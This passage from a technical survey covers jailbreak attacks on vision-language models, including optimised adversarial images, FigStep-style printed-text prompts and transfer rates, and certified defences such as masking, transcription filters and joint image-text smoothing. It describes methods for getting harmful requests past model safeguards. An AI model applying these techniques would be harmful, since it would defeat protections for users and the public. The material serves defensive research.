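$Q$ is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two networks always give equal outputs, so any change to $x$ affects both equally. If an attacker instead adds $\delta$ to each network's internal vector, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. With $w = (1,0)$, $\delta = (3,0)$ and a quarter turn for $Q$, the changes are 3 and 0. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first network typically has about 1/64 as large an effect on the second, and that effect is equally likely to be in the same direction or the opposite one.

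The experiments mostly agree with this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Universal perturbations of the pixels transferred between them, but perturbations of their internal layers mostly didn't. Optimised vectors placed before a text also failed to transfer between independently built language models. They did transfer between versions of one Llama model that had received different further training but still had very similar internal vectors.

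Gupta and colleagues made text suffixes on two vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. They argue that text is the real input for such a model, while an image acts more like a change to internal vectors because each projector converts it differently. The attacks did transfer when they skipped the projector and optimised the vectors that follow it.

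The weakness of this explanation is that pixels are also an input, both for a classifier and for a vision-language model. The proof shows that pixel attacks transfer between models that compute the same function, so when transfer fails, the models must respond differently to unusual pixels. The projector is a plausible reason, but the distinction between inputs and internal vectors doesn't predict this. Text attacks don't always transfer either, as Meade and colleagues found for GCG suffixes.

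Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) reported more success in a later reply, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimised one image on a single open model and tested it on five others. Harmful requests from one collection succeeded 71% of the time on average with the image and 41% without an attack. On a second collection, the rates were 52% and 6%. The difference was smaller on three small commercial models of an earlier generation, at 32% compared with 20%.

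Some of this effect comes from an instruction that the attack adds to the text. On four of the open models, requests from the second collection succeeded 25% of the time with this instruction alone and 58% of the time with the image as well. During the search for the image, Cui and colleagues moved, rotated and resized it at random, as Brown and colleagues did with their patch, and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Without these steps and a related limit on pixel values, the success rate fell from 58% to 30%.

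The random changes also produced patterns in the image that look like writing. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer between models because many vision-language models learn to read printed text. They based this on how the images look, so it isn't clear whether the models process the patterns as words.

### Words inside the picture

An attacker can also print words in the picture. FigStep, a 2023 attack by Yichen Gong and colleagues, presents a harmful request as an unfinished printed list and asks the model to complete it. In tests by Cui and colleagues, it succeeded 67% of the time on the five open models, close to the 71% for their optimised image. FigStep needs no gradient or access to any model, but it needs a new picture for each request. It can also reduce compliance. One model complied with 80% of the requests when they were sent as ordinary text, but only 48% when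 they were sent in this form.

Words printed in an image are both a patch and an insertion. They replace the pixels in a limited region, by any amount, and leave the typed request intact. The attacker chooses words rather than pixel values, and the attack works because the model can interpret them. A sentence keeps its meaning in another font or a few pixels to the left, so it should survive changes that defeated Liu and colleagues' picture. It should also transfer to any model that reads well and follows what it reads, regardless of the model's projector. Models that read better may be easier to attack in this way.

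Some patch defences still apply. PatchCleanser's proof holds for any pixels in a patch, so its certificate for an image classifier covers a printed word as well as a noise pattern, if one mask hides it. On a screenshot, a mask large enough to hide a paragraph may also hide what the user asked about. Comparing free-text answers across masked copies of an image would need a method like the keyword counts in RobustRAG. Detectors based on noise or sharp edges are less promising, because ordinary web pages are full of printed words.

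A defender can transcribe the text in an image and give the transcript to a text defence. Erase-and-check could then use a safety filter to look for a harmful request in the transcript. Its guarantee would hold only if the transcript matched what the vision-language model reads, and an attacker could look for lettering that the transcription program and the model read differently. A perplexity filter would miss a fluent sentence, just as it does in typed text.

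Removing all the words from an image is too crude for most uses, since someone who photographs a sign often wants to know what it says. The model should read the words without following any instructions they contain, because the person who painted the sign has no right to change the user's request.

### Certifying the picture and the text together

A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be hateful in combination. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study safety filters for such cases in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They assume an attacker can both add up to $d$ tokens to the text and change the image by an L2 distance of up to $\epsilon$.

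Separate certificates for the text and the image aren't enough. Suppose a filter flags a pair when its score is above 0.5, and the clean score is 0.9. If the worst text change lowers the score by 0.3 and the worst image change does the same, each leaves 0.6 and the pair is still flagged. Together they may leave 0.3. A joint certificate has to bound the lowest score over all permitted combinations:

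$$\min_{\text{at most } d \text{ added tokens},\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} g(x_{\text{adv}}) > \tau$$

To compute $g$, the defence makes many noisy copies of the pair, replacing some tokens at random and adding random noise to the pixels. The value of $g$ is the share of copies that the filter labels unsafe, and the defence flags the pair if $g$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

The proof uses the worst filter that could have produced the share measured on the clean pair. For each noisy copy, it compares the probability of getting that copy from the attacked pair with the probability of getting it from the clean pair. The ratio of these probabilities is the product of a text ratio and an image ratio. The worst filter labels a copy unsafe only if this product is low, because such copies become rarer under the attack.

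Delattre and colleagues use one threshold for the product of the two ratios, because separate limits would select the wrong copies. For example, a copy with a text ratio of 4 and an image ratio of 1/8 has a product of 1/2, so it belongs in the worst case before a copy with two ratios of 1. A rule that required each ratio to be at most 2 would leave it out. Because the image noise varies continuously, they can adjust the threshold until the selected share matches the measured one exactly, then compute the lowest possible share under attack.

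They tested the method on memes whose image and text were each safe alone but unsafe together. They averaged the results over 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful certificate.

| Certificate | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint certificate loses little, but its two averages don't apply to the same attack, because the image radius of 3.76 allows only one added token. With three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at best, and with five tokens it was close to zero. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone. Certifying each example with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds, compared with 156 seconds for the image-only certificate.

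The radii also depend on the very low threshold that Chen and colleagues used, 0.000046, which carries the same risk of false alarms. If the filter flags half of the noisy copies and the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 1, the image-only formula gives a radius of 3.9 at this threshold and zero at a threshold of 0.5.

An L2 limit also suits faint changes better than patches. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 3.76 lets an attacker turn fewer than five pixels from black to white, which is too few for a printed word. Delattre and colleagues had also removed the words from the memes' images before the test. MMCert, a 2024 method, instead limits how many elements of each input can change, which is closer to a patch combined with inserted text. A defence of this type certified none of the memes when Delattre and colleagues tried it. It classifies small random samples of the image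 and text, which too rarely kept the combination that made a meme unsafe.
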